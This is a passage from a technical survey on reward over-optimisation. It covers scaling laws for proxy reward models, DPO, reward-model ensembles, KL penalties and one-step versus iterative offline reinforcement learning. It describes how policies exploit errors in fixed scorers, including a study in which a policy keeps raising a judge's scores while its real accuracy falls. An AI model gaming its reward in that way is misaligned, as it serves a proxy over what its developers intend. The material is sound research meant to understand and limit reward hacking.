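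Gao and colleagues expect that most of the fall comes from answers unlike those on which the reward model was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may go on rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping. On this account, b measures how poorly the reward model scores unfamiliar answers, and larger reward models have a smaller b because they score such answers better. This is close to the staleness explanation, since the reward model was trained only on answers from the starting policy. But Gao and colleagues inferred it from the shape of the curves and didn't test it separately. The tail-competition result of Yano and colleagues suggests that a fall can also happen with familiar answers, if scores vary more among wrong answers than among right ones.

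The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes over-optimisation as a measurement problem, not a generalisation problem, because the policy's proxy score also improves on held-out questions. This is right about the policy, which has not simply memorised its training questions. But if the explanation based on unfamiliar answers is correct, the measurement is wrong because the reward model fails to generalise to the policy's new answers.

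### The size of the proxy's training set

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons as well as the size of the reward model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences little better than chance, and optimising against them gave poor gold scores. Above that threshold, all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. More data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, as the small-dataset explanation predicts.

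Larger reward models did not need substantially fewer comparisons than small ones to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues caution that this contradicted some of their other internal results and may be specific to their set-up.

They also checked whether the smallest datasets failed because they allowed too few training steps. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times takes as many steps as going through 8,000 once. On held-out data, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000. Guessing gives 0.693. The extra passes made no difference to the gold score after optimisation, whereas the extra comparisons raised it considerably, so the smallest datasets failed because they contained too little information.

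The constants a and b changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but their dependence on the number of comparisons in the training data was "not as cleanly described", and the researchers could not find a simple rule for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimisation, however they reached that loss. If so, a developer could compensate for scarce data by using a larger reward model, at least above the threshold, and the number of comparisons would matter only through its effect on the reward model's accuracy.

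### Training directly on preference pairs

Since 2023, many developers have stopped using a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs. For each pair, it makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting policy. Over-optimisation can still occur, even though there is no frozen scorer for the policy to exploit.

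Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs of summaries. They tried DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven settings of a constant β that controls how far the policy may move. For the gold standard, they had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as the settings allowed more movement. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of over-optimisation almost at once, and the largest was the most resistant. They saw similar trends with Gemma2-2B on a dataset of conversations.

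Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a parabola in KL divergence. Their formula for best-of-n, a parabola in d, fitted about equally well. The results therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't show which formula is right.

In runs with loose limits on how far the policy could move, performance peaked after about a quarter of a single pass through the data, or 23,000 pairs, and then fell. At 128 pairs per step this is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. Every step up to the peak had used new pairs, so neither repetition nor a shortage of new pairs can have caused the fall. But all the pairs came from a fixed collection, which did not change as the policy did.

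Rafailov and colleagues base their explanation on answers that are missing from the data. Suppose the dataset has one preferred and one rejected answer to a question, and the starting policy gives each a probability of 0.2 and all other answers together 0.6. Training might change these probabilities to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, or to 0.04, 0.01 and 0.95. DPO's loss is the same in both cases because the preferred answer is four times as likely as the rejected one. But in the second case the policy almost always writes an answer about which the dataset has no information.

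They give an even more extreme example, in which the data contain only two answers and each has won one comparison against the other. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the two minimises the loss, but so does one that puts all its probability on a third answer nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny share of the possible answers, so they leave a policy the same freedom over vastly more unjudged answers. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data, and the probability of the sequences in the pair could shrink markedly.

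More comparison pairs would constrain the reward model's scores for more answers, so this is partly a problem of too little data. But the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, and no realistic dataset could cover them all. The data need to include the kinds of answer the policy is moving towards.

The form of the loss makes some difference, and IPO over-optimised less than DPO. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, so if the preferences are consistent, training always pushes it wider. IPO has a target gap and penalises overshooting it, which makes it more like the fixed target in the worked example. SLiC, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough but doesn't pull it back, behaved much like DPO.

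Developers can't rely on training metrics to tell when further training starts to do harm. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs and its win rate. Longer answers are DPO's best-known side effect, but penalising length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### Ensembles and KL penalties

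If the harm comes from answers about which the data provide too little information, identifying those answers should help. Coste and colleagues did this by training five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The models should agree on an answer's score if the data determine it, and may differ otherwise. Worst-case optimisation gives each answer the lowest of the five scores, while uncertainty-weighted optimisation gives it their average minus a penalty proportional to their variance.

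In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, neither method over-optimised, even with a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong. Ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with the wrong labels included. Four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, both methods reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. A small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped the fall in performance without noticeably limiting the policy's gains. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which limited the policy's gains considerably.

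With the noisy labels, disagreement among the five reward models grew by about 2.5 times during training when the policy optimised their plain average, as the policy moved towards answers that only some of the five overrated. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. But an ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members share, and these five had learned from identical data. If the labels consistently favoured flattery, all five models would favour it too.

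Gao and colleagues were more sceptical about KL penalties. In their experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner at a point on the same curve, so it worked like early stopping and did not raise the peak. They add that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Coste and colleagues' results fit this reading: a penalty alone prevented the fall by reducing the gain, while the ensemble changed the score being optimised and so allowed a higher peak.

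It is less certain that the combination removes the turning point altogether. Coste and colleagues trained most policies for 3,000 steps, so they could not have seen a later fall in those runs. They also kept their reward models fixed throughout, and leave open whether ensembles would help as much if developers regularly retrained the reward model on new human judgements.

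## How the amount of preference data limits the gain

Aouad and colleagues derive their rule for the effect of dataset size from a simplified model of choosing among answers, then test it on trained reward models. In their model, the gain grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A small dataset therefore limits how far a policy can improve, but collecting far more data raises the limit only a little.

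### A simplified model of choosing answers

We can model the possible answers as a large set whose gold scores are independent draws from a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. For any prompt, each answer has the same probability p of being admissible, meaning that it is a candidate for that prompt. Annotators compare M pairs of answers and record which answer they prefer in each pair. The developers choose the pairs without knowing the gold scores or which answers the next prompt will make admissible.

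The starting policy picks an admissible answer without using any information about gold scores, so its average score is μ. The trained policy may use the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the starting policy can't exceed a budget of K nats. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain over μ obeys:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The KL budget limits the gain because high scores are rare under the starting policy. Its scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and shifting the whole distribution up by g raises the average by g with the least KL divergence. That divergence is g²/(2σ²) nats, so a budget of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). The policy can gain up to two standard deviations with 2 nats and up to four with 8 nats. This limit would apply even if the developers knew every gold score.

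The comparisons limit the gain because they cover only some of the answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of those are admissible for a new prompt. The developers know nothing about the other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. To get a limit that holds for every method, the proof assumes the developers know the exact gold scores of all the compared answers, which is far more than they could learn from comparisons. Their best choice is then the highest-scoring admissible answer, whose score averages at most σ√(2 log N) above μ when there are N to choose from. Replacing N with 2pM + 1, where the 1 counts the option of choosing an unknown answer, gives the second limit.

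A policy can come fairly close to this ceiling. Suppose the developers pick about √(2M) answers and have annotators compare every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, they can rank 774 answers completely. For each prompt, the policy then samples about e^K of the admissible ranked answers, or all of them if there are fewer, and returns the best. When K and p√M are large, its gain is at least about σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))). Because log √M is half of log M, this is within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling.

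This pattern holds even if annotators sometimes prefer the worse answer, which is more likely when the two scores are close. The developers can then rank answers by how many comparisons each one wins. With enough answers, this ranking is nearly as good as an exact one, but it takes more comparisons.

### Matching training pressure to data

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget, K, should grow at the same rate as log(pM). If K grows more slowly, the policy misses gains that the data could support. Growing K faster doesn't raise the ceiling on the gain, and the policy may start to exploit the proxy's mistakes.

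For best-of-n with many candidates, the KL divergence is about log n − 1, so the advice amounts to increasing n in proportion to the number of comparisons, M. The ranking method above supports increasing n only in proportion to √M. In theory, then, doubling the dataset justifies increasing the KL divergence by between 0.35 and 0.69 nats.

The following table gives the limits for two values of p. The largest useful budget is log(1 + 2pM), because a larger K can't raise the ceiling.

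| Comparisons (M) | Largest useful K, p = 1 | Ceiling on gain, p = 1 | Largest useful K, p = 0.01 | Ceiling on gain, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ | 3.0 nats | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.5σ | 5.3 nats | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 12.2 nats | 4.9σ | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 nats | 5.4σ | 9.9 nats | 4.5σ |

With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the ceiling by a factor of only about 1.4. Raising it by another 10% would take about 21 million comparisons in total. With p = 0.01, the same thousandfold increase raises the ceiling by a factor of 1.8, because only about 20 of the answers in the 1,000-comparison dataset are admissible for any one prompt.

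Nobody knows p for a real dataset. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data carry over from one prompt to another. Their rule can therefore guide a developer who is enlarging a dataset, but it doesn't give the right budget for the first dataset.

### Testing the law on reward models

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They used a 4-billion-parameter language model to generate 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts that people had put to chatbots. Pairing the answers to each prompt gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and were trained on anywhere from 600 comparisons to all 300,000.

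They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each training-set size M, they found the number of candidates that gave best-of-n its highest average gold score and recorded the gain at that point. They then fitted four curves to these peak gains, each with two adjustable constants. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

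The law fitted nearly as well for the larger proxies, accounting for 98.9% of the variation with 1.7 billion parameters and 97.2% with 4 billion. It also held for exponential tilting, used in place of best-of-n. Exponential tilting weights each answer by the exponential of its proxy score, and approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Adding random errors that changed 33.6% of the labels lowered the fits to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

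These results are much stronger evidence against fast growth than for growth as √(log M). Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) is nearly linear in log M, so the two curves differ by at most about 4% of the total rise if they share the same endpoints. For the smallest proxy, a statistical test could not distinguish the two, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels contained errors. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

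The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, and each training step used 600 comparisons, so the number of prompts and steps grew with the amount of data. The smallest training set covered two prompts and allowed one step, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and allowed 500. Some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts or longer training. Gao and colleagues found that repeating a small dataset hardly helped, which suggests that extra steps alone are not the main cause, but their smallest runs were much longer than one step.

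The theory fits the experiment only loosely. In the theory, a comparison is useful only if one of the two answers is admissible for a later prompt, and developers learn nothing about answers they haven't compared. But none of the experiment's test prompts appeared in training, so every gain came from the proxy generalising to new answers. The gold scores were not exactly bell-shaped either. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, low scores were more spread out than high ones.

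The fits describe only the height of the peak. The researchers plotted gold scores against the number of candidates for proxies trained on 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons, but did not fit a rule for where the scores peak. Their advice on how to set K therefore rests on the theory. The experiment also stopped at 8,192 candidates, or about 8 nats, while the largest useful budget for 300,000 comparisons is 13.3 nats if p = 1.

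### Why the ceiling doesn't predict a fall

In the simplified model, exceeding the useful KL budget brings no further gain but does no harm. The proxy in the proof gives each answer its expected gold score given the comparisons. An answer that nobody has compared gets μ, which is right on average. The policy's average gold score therefore equals its average proxy score, and both stay level once the policy has used all the information in the comparisons. The fall in gold score in real experiments must have another cause, such as a proxy that overrates some of the answers it hasn't been trained on.

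Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse a proxy with errors of this kind. They measure the shortfall between the answer that best-of-n returns and what a good policy would achieve. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most:

C/n + ε√n

Here C is larger when the starting policy seldom writes good answers, and ε is the typical size of the reward model's error on the starting policy's answers. The first term falls as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because the reward model's worst errors may be on rare answers, and selection can make those answers up to n times as likely. This can multiply the average squared error by up to n, and so the typical error by up to √n. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows this way, so the rise is not only the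 result of a loose bound.

The best n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3). If the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, M, as in the worked example, the best n grows only with the cube root of M. A thousand times more data would then justify ten times as many candidates, or 2.3 extra nats, whereas the rule of Aouad and colleagues would allow 6.9 extra nats. The smaller figure is safer when a developer doesn't know where the reward model's errors lie, because it guards against the worst case.

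*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a theory in which the fall can be much deeper. In it, a highly capable agent pursues a fixed proxy for what its designers want. The theory assumes that untrained behaviour is fairly harmless, but that fully optimising an arbitrary goal usually has a terrible outcome. Suppose, as a simple case, that 1% of outcomes are safe and that any particular outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible for the agent. The designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to rank safe ones highly in every situation that may arise. By the paper's formula, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about the designers' preferences for the agent to reach a safe outcome even half the time. One comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designers would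 need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very little information can still help if the designers limit optimisation enough, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". It requires only that some untrained policies are better than others. Their main calculation treats the value of each outcome as independent of the rest, which rules out the usual kind of generalisation. They argue that even if groups of similar outcomes shared a value, the amount of information required would still be enormous.

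### Other measurements of dataset size

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether smaller datasets lead to over-optimisation. They trained reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with and without errors in a quarter of the labels. They repeated each run with four random seeds and used the reward models to choose among up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

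Over-optimisation was generally more apparent with less data and with more labelling errors, but there were many exceptions. In some runs, the gold score fell from the start. In others, including some with 80,000 comparisons and labelling errors, it fell or stayed level, then rose at large n. A developer therefore can't rely on dataset size alone to predict a particular reward model's turning point. Khalaf and colleagues instead propose scoring a sample of answers with both the proxy and the gold standard, then calculating the best n from the two sets of scores.

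This calibration can be no more accurate than the gold standard. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used a 32-billion-parameter judge of short stories as its gold standard. The judge's choices matched Reddit users' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but this doesn't establish that they match people's preferences among the stories a policy writes after much training.

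Smaller judges learned from the gold judge's verdicts on a single set of about 21,800 story pairs. Some gave a verdict immediately and others reasoned first. The reasoning judges matched the gold verdicts more often, but in seven of eight comparisons the policies trained against them peaked at a lower gold rating. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. Before it learned from any of the story pairs, the same model was only 60% accurate as a judge, compared with 83% afterward. Yet a policy trained against that earlier version had a gold rating of 542 at step 460.

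The number of available comparisons can't explain the difference between the two kinds of judge. The result also counts against the idea, for which Gao and colleagues found weak evidence, that comparisons matter only through their effect on the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. But the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, and a partial check with another gold judge was inconclusive.

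In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems with known answers, so they didn't need a gold model. Their judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a general-purpose language model that they did not fit to any comparisons for the task. They kept the judge fixed and trained a stronger model to convince it. Accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then fell, while the judge's scores on the same problems kept rising. A policy can therefore over-optimise a fixed scorer even when the scorer's mistakes don't come from a small preference dataset.

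The choice of which answers the annotators compare also matters. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on up to 200,000 preferences, with a larger reward model simulating the annotators. In the standard method, all the compared answers came from the starting policy. Another method updated its policy and its reward model after every 64 comparisons, and chose new pairs of answers that its reward model was most uncertain about. It did as well with fewer than 20,000 comparisons as the standard method did with 200,000.

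Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to grow to a thousandfold at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates well beyond their data. Aouad and colleagues' ceiling doesn't cover this method, because their proof requires developers to choose the pairs without knowing anything about the gold scores. The slow growth they found applies to a dataset collected in advance, and a developer who chooses new comparisons during training may get much more from each one.

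## One step or many steps of improvement from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on a fixed record of past behaviour. Developers use it where letting a partly trained policy act would be expensive or unsafe, as with many robots. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy that overrates an action will try it and receive a lower reward than predicted, which helps correct the error. Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, point out that offline training lacks this correction because the policy never acts during training.

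Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, compared one round of policy improvement using a learned signal with repeated rounds, all from a fixed dataset. One round often did better, even though the repeated methods recomputed the signal as the policy changed.

### Three ways to use the same data

The behaviour policy is the policy that collected the data. Each entry in the dataset records a state (the situation the policy was in), the action it took, the reward and the state that followed. Developers use these records to train a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward a policy will collect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. Later rewards count for less in this total. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1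 − γ) = 10.

The network learns from the consistency rule that an action's value should equal its reward plus γ times the value of the next action. The dataset contains that next action when developers evaluate the behaviour policy, but evaluating a new policy requires the value of the action that the new policy would choose, and the dataset may contain nothing like it.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' one-step method estimates Q for the behaviour policy, then trains a new policy to choose actions with high estimates, with a KL penalty for moving away from the behaviour policy. Their multi-step method repeats both steps five times, re-estimating Q for each new policy from the same data. Their iterative method alternates continuously between the two, making two small updates to the Q estimate for each small update to the policy.

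"One step" means one round of estimation and improvement, not one weight update. All three methods updated the policy network 100,000 times. In the one-step method, the scorer stays fixed during those updates, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move. The other two methods refresh the scorer, but from a fixed dataset.

### The comparison

The researchers tested the methods on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. Its "medium" datasets come from a partly trained policy, its "medium-expert" datasets add data from an expert policy, and its "random" datasets come from a random policy. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. For each method and dataset, they tried six strengths of the KL penalty and averaged 10 training runs at the best one. The table also gives their results for simply imitating the data.

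| Dataset | Imitation | One step | Five steps | Continuous iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 42.1 | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| walker2d-medium | 70.2 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| hopper-medium | 49.8 | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 60.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 93.6 | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 48.1 | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
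| halfcheetah-random | 2.2 | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| walker2d-random | 0.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| hopper-random | 2.6 | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

On hopper-medium, one step of improvement gained 33.5 points over imitation, while the repeated methods gained only 3.2 and 4.4. One step scored clearly higher on all three medium datasets. On halfcheetah-random the order reversed, and continuous iteration scored more than twice as much as one step.

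This comparison somewhat favored the repeated methods because the researchers chose the penalty strengths by running trained policies in the simulator, which a developer with only a dataset can't do. One-step learning worked well over a wide range of strengths, but the iterative method often began to learn and then collapsed when the penalty was weak. A developer who had to guess the right strength would probably see a bigger difference between the two methods.

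However, the researchers left out refinements that other iterative methods use, such as ensembles and early stopping. D4RL's creators had tested several of those methods, and the best of them reached 58.8 on hopper-medium, far below the one-step score of 83.3. On halfcheetah-random the best reached 35.4, so the advantage of iteration there is larger than the table suggests.

Goo and Niekum independently reached a similar result. They estimated the behaviour policy's values once, chose the actions with the highest estimates, and matched or beat iterative methods on part of D4RL. They also found that one round isn't safe by itself. In one test, their value network learned to ignore the action and base its estimates only on the state, so a bad action missing from the data could receive as high a value as any other. They fixed this by training the network to give low values to unfamiliar actions,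 which has much the same effect as the KL penalty.

### Distribution shift

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trace the failures of iteration to two causes. The first is distribution shift, the growing difference between what the new policy does and what the dataset contains. A dataset of a million steps may include only a few thousand that are informative about a policy that behaves very differently, so the effective sample shrinks as the policy changes. This is a form of staleness in which the data go out of date rather than the signal.

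To measure it, they saved policies at intervals during iterative training on halfcheetah-medium. For each one, they trained a value network from scratch on separate data from a policy that imitated the behaviour policy. They ran the saved policies in the simulator to find their true values. The squared error of the new estimates tended to be larger for policies further from the behaviour policy, and generally grew during training. Nobody had optimised a policy against these new estimates, so reuse of the data can't explain this error.

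A strong KL penalty keeps the policy close to the data and the error small, but it also means the behaviour policy's values are nearly as informative as newly estimated ones, so all three methods end up with similar scores. Iteration is useful only if the policy can move far enough for its values to change, but moving that far also makes the estimates less reliable.

### Errors as a hidden reward

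The other cause is what Brandfonbrener and colleagues call "iterative error exploitation". Let ε(s, a) be the error that the dataset introduces at a particular state and action, perhaps because the few recorded rewards there were unusually high. The estimated values, written Q̂, then obey:

Q̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + ε(s, a) + γ × (average Q̂ of the next state and action)

Here r is the true average reward. The last term contains another reward and another error, and so does the term after that. Substituting repeatedly gives:

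Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) + average of (ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + …)

where ε₀ is the error at the present step, ε₁ the error at the next step, and so on along the path the policy takes. The errors add up in exactly the same way as rewards. Q̂ is therefore the correct value of the policy in an imaginary world that pays r + ε instead of r.

Suppose the reward estimated from the data is 0.1 too high in one state, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. This error raises the estimated value of a policy that passes through the state once by at most 0.1, but it raises the estimated value of a policy that stays there forever by 1. Each round of improvement favours policies with high estimated values, so the policy spends more time in overrated states. Re-estimating its value from the same data then raises the estimate further, because the policy now collects more of the overestimated reward.

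The one-step method is less vulnerable to this problem. It estimates the value of taking one new action and then returning to the behavior recorded in the dataset, where data is plentiful and errors are mostly small. It can still choose an overrated action, but it can't plan a long route to an overrated state and stay there.

The derivation assumes that ε is the same for every policy. This is only roughly true with neural networks, but the argument still holds if the errors are strongly correlated from one round to the next. They probably are, because they depend mainly on the data and each new estimate starts from the previous one. Collecting new data in every round would break this correlation.

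### A gridworld with a hundred trajectories

Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a small example in which the errors are the same for every policy. An agent moves around a 15-by-15 grid. The top right corner always gives a reward of 1. The 29 squares along the left and bottom walls give random rewards with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. The agent knows how each move changes its position, so it has to estimate only the rewards.

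The data are 100 trajectories of 100 moves each. The behaviour policy acts optimally 20% of the time and at random the other 80%, so it tends to drift towards the good corner and away from the noisy walls. Some wall squares therefore appear in few records. An action tried once in such a square has a 31% chance of appearing to give a positive reward. After 16 tries, the chance is about 2%.

Discounting can make a false reward nearby look much more valuable than a real one far away. With γ = 0.9, collecting the corner's reward forever is worth 10 to an agent in that corner, but only about 0.5 to one in the opposite corner, 28 moves away. If a square near the distant agent seems to give a reward of 0.5 per step and the agent can stay there, the square looks worth 5.

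In the run the researchers illustrate, the policy after one round of improvement had the highest true value. In later rounds, the overestimates spread across the grid and the policy got worse. The agent recalculated its values exactly in every round, but always from the same 10,000 moves.

Without a penalty, repeating these exact calculations would eventually reach the best policy for the estimated rewards and stay there. The gridworld is therefore a fixed-target problem like the one in the worked example, so the damage has a limit. That limit is not guaranteed with neural networks. Goo and Niekum warn that values can diverge when training combines a network, data from a different policy, and estimates that depend on other estimates. Evaluating only the behaviour policy avoids the second condition.

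### Testing the values on independent data

In a robot task, we can't observe ε directly, but we should be able to detect its effects. If the policy has exploited errors in its own value estimates, those estimates should be too high on average. Estimates from independent data should still be inaccurate, but not consistently too high, because the policy's training could not exploit their particular errors.

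Brandfonbrener and colleagues checked this with the saved halfcheetah policies and the new, independent value networks that they had used to measure distribution shift. They compared the value estimates from training and from the new networks with the rewards the policies earned starting from 1,000 recorded states and actions. The estimates from training were too high. Those from the new networks did not have the same bias, although their squared error also tended to grow. The policy's own training had therefore produced much of the overestimate. This result comes from one dataset and one method, but it agrees with the derivation and the gridworld.

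It also shows why recomputing a signal from the same data may not help. The iterative method updated its value estimate twice for every policy update, so its signal was almost never out of date, but the data stayed the same. A developer can apply the same idea to check a policy by keeping part of the dataset out of training and using that part to estimate the final policy's value. This would show whether the policy had exploited accidental errors, though distribution shift would still make the new estimate less accurate.

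### Coverage and the case for more rounds

Repeated rounds of improvement spread correct information as well as errors. If the behaviour policy rarely reaches a reward, its value estimates for states far from the reward will barely reflect it. After one round of improvement, the new policy reaches the reward more often. A second round, which one-step learning omits, estimates values under this new policy, so the estimates for distant states reflect the reward more strongly and the policy can learn to reach it from further away.

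Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that many steps can work better than one when the dataset is large and covers many states and actions. One step is often better when the behaviour policy is already fairly good but has left much of the environment unexplored. They can't say exactly when each is better, and describe the lack of a clear theory as a main limitation of their work.

A second gridworld shows that dataset size alone doesn't determine whether one step or many steps works better. It had the same grid, penalty and number of trajectories as the first, but the optimal part of the behaviour policy was replaced with a policy that always moves down and left. The data included many more visits to the noisy walls and fewer to the good corner. Repeated improvement did much better than one step, because the errors were smaller and the behaviour policy's own values were less informative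 about the corner. Both datasets contained 10,000 moves, so the dataset conjecture can explain the reversal only if "small" means small in the places that matter.

They found a similar trade-off in the halfcheetah task when they mixed random and medium data in different proportions, keeping the total size the same. Iteration outperformed one step on purely random data, but replacing a surprisingly small share of the random trajectories with medium ones reversed the ranking.

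### Later work on offline learning

*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) compares one large step with several smaller ones. It starts from TD3+BC, an offline method that trains a policy to choose high-value actions and penalises it for moving away from the recorded ones. If T is the permitted amount of movement, each stage of the four-stage version has a budget of T/4. The first policy stays near the recorded actions, and each later policy stays near the one before it.

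On nine D4RL datasets, average scores were similar for T up to 1.5, at 66.6 with one stage and 69.1 with four. For T between 1.5 and 10, they were 41.9 with one stage and 79.9 with four. For T between 10 and 40, they fell to 19.3 and 41.4. The four-stage version therefore works over a much wider range of T, but it also fails when T is large enough.

The middle range overstates the practical difference between one stage and four. The researchers set its limits after seeing the results, starting it just above the point where one stage did best and ending it before performance with four stages had fallen much. When they instead chose T for each method on two of the simulated robots and tested it on the third, the averages were 74.8 for one stage and 78.4 for four.

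It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from taking several steps. The first of the four policies is TD3+BC with a quarter of the budget, and it already scored 70.4 in the middle range. The network learns its values using next actions from this first policy, so the later policies can move further without affecting the value estimates. In another test, Choi and colleagues kept the later policies near the first one instead of near their immediate predecessors. The average score hardly changed, though staying near the immediate predecessor scored 24.9 points higher on hopper-medium and 32.8 lower on halfcheetah-expert. These results support keeping the value estimates close to the data, but they don't show that repeated improvement is better in general.

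Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, found an advantage for one-step learning in a different kind of problem. They studied a method that learns from a dataset without rewards so that it can later produce a policy for any reward a developer specifies. The original method simultaneously learns a policy and a description of where that policy will lead, and each depends on the other. Their one-step version learns only where the fixed behaviour policy will lead and improves on that policy once.

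In small test problems, the one-step version's errors were about 100,000 times smaller. Across 10 simulated control domains, its policies scored 24% better on average without further training. Zheng and colleagues attribute the original method's trouble to a circular dependence that can prevent training from converging. That explanation doesn't depend on the dataset being small. The one-step version does, however, give up the aim of finding the best policy for each reward.

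Other researchers have tried to make each round of iteration safer. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, reduce every estimated advantage according to how noisy it is. If true advantages have variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², they multiply the estimate by:

τ²/(τ² + σ²)

With r = σ²/τ², this becomes 1/(1 + r), the best step size in the worked example. An action that looks good only because of a noisy estimate then has little effect on training. The rule improved average performance in several kinds of reinforcement learning, including four offline tasks. But it assumes that the errors are independent and average to zero, and repeated use of one dataset tends to produce errors that violate both assumptions.

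*RL-100* (2025) trains robots to handle objects by updating a policy offline several times, accepting each update only if a separate evaluation predicts an improvement. The robot then collects more data, and the process repeats. The evaluation can also be wrong because it doesn't run the robot, but the new data provide a chance to correct its mistakes.

### Why a small step is safer

An older theory explains why one limited improvement is comparatively safe. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) examines a policy that always chooses the action with the highest estimated value. If the largest error in the value estimates is e, this new policy can be worse than the old one by up to 2γe/(1 − γ), which is 18e when γ = 0.9 and 198e when γ = 0.99.

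Even perfectly estimated advantages are reliable only near the policy they were computed for, because an action's advantage is the extra reward from taking that action once and then following that policy. For example, a side road may save a driver two minutes if they then rejoin the main road, but not if they also turn off at every later junction.

The gain from a new policy exactly equals the sum of the old policy's advantages for the new policy's actions, over all the states that the new policy visits. But developers don't know which states the new policy will visit until they run it, so they use the states that the old policy visited. This gives a good approximation if the two policies are similar.

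Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended a bound by Kakade and Langford to show how much this approximation can cost:

true gain ≥ L − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)²

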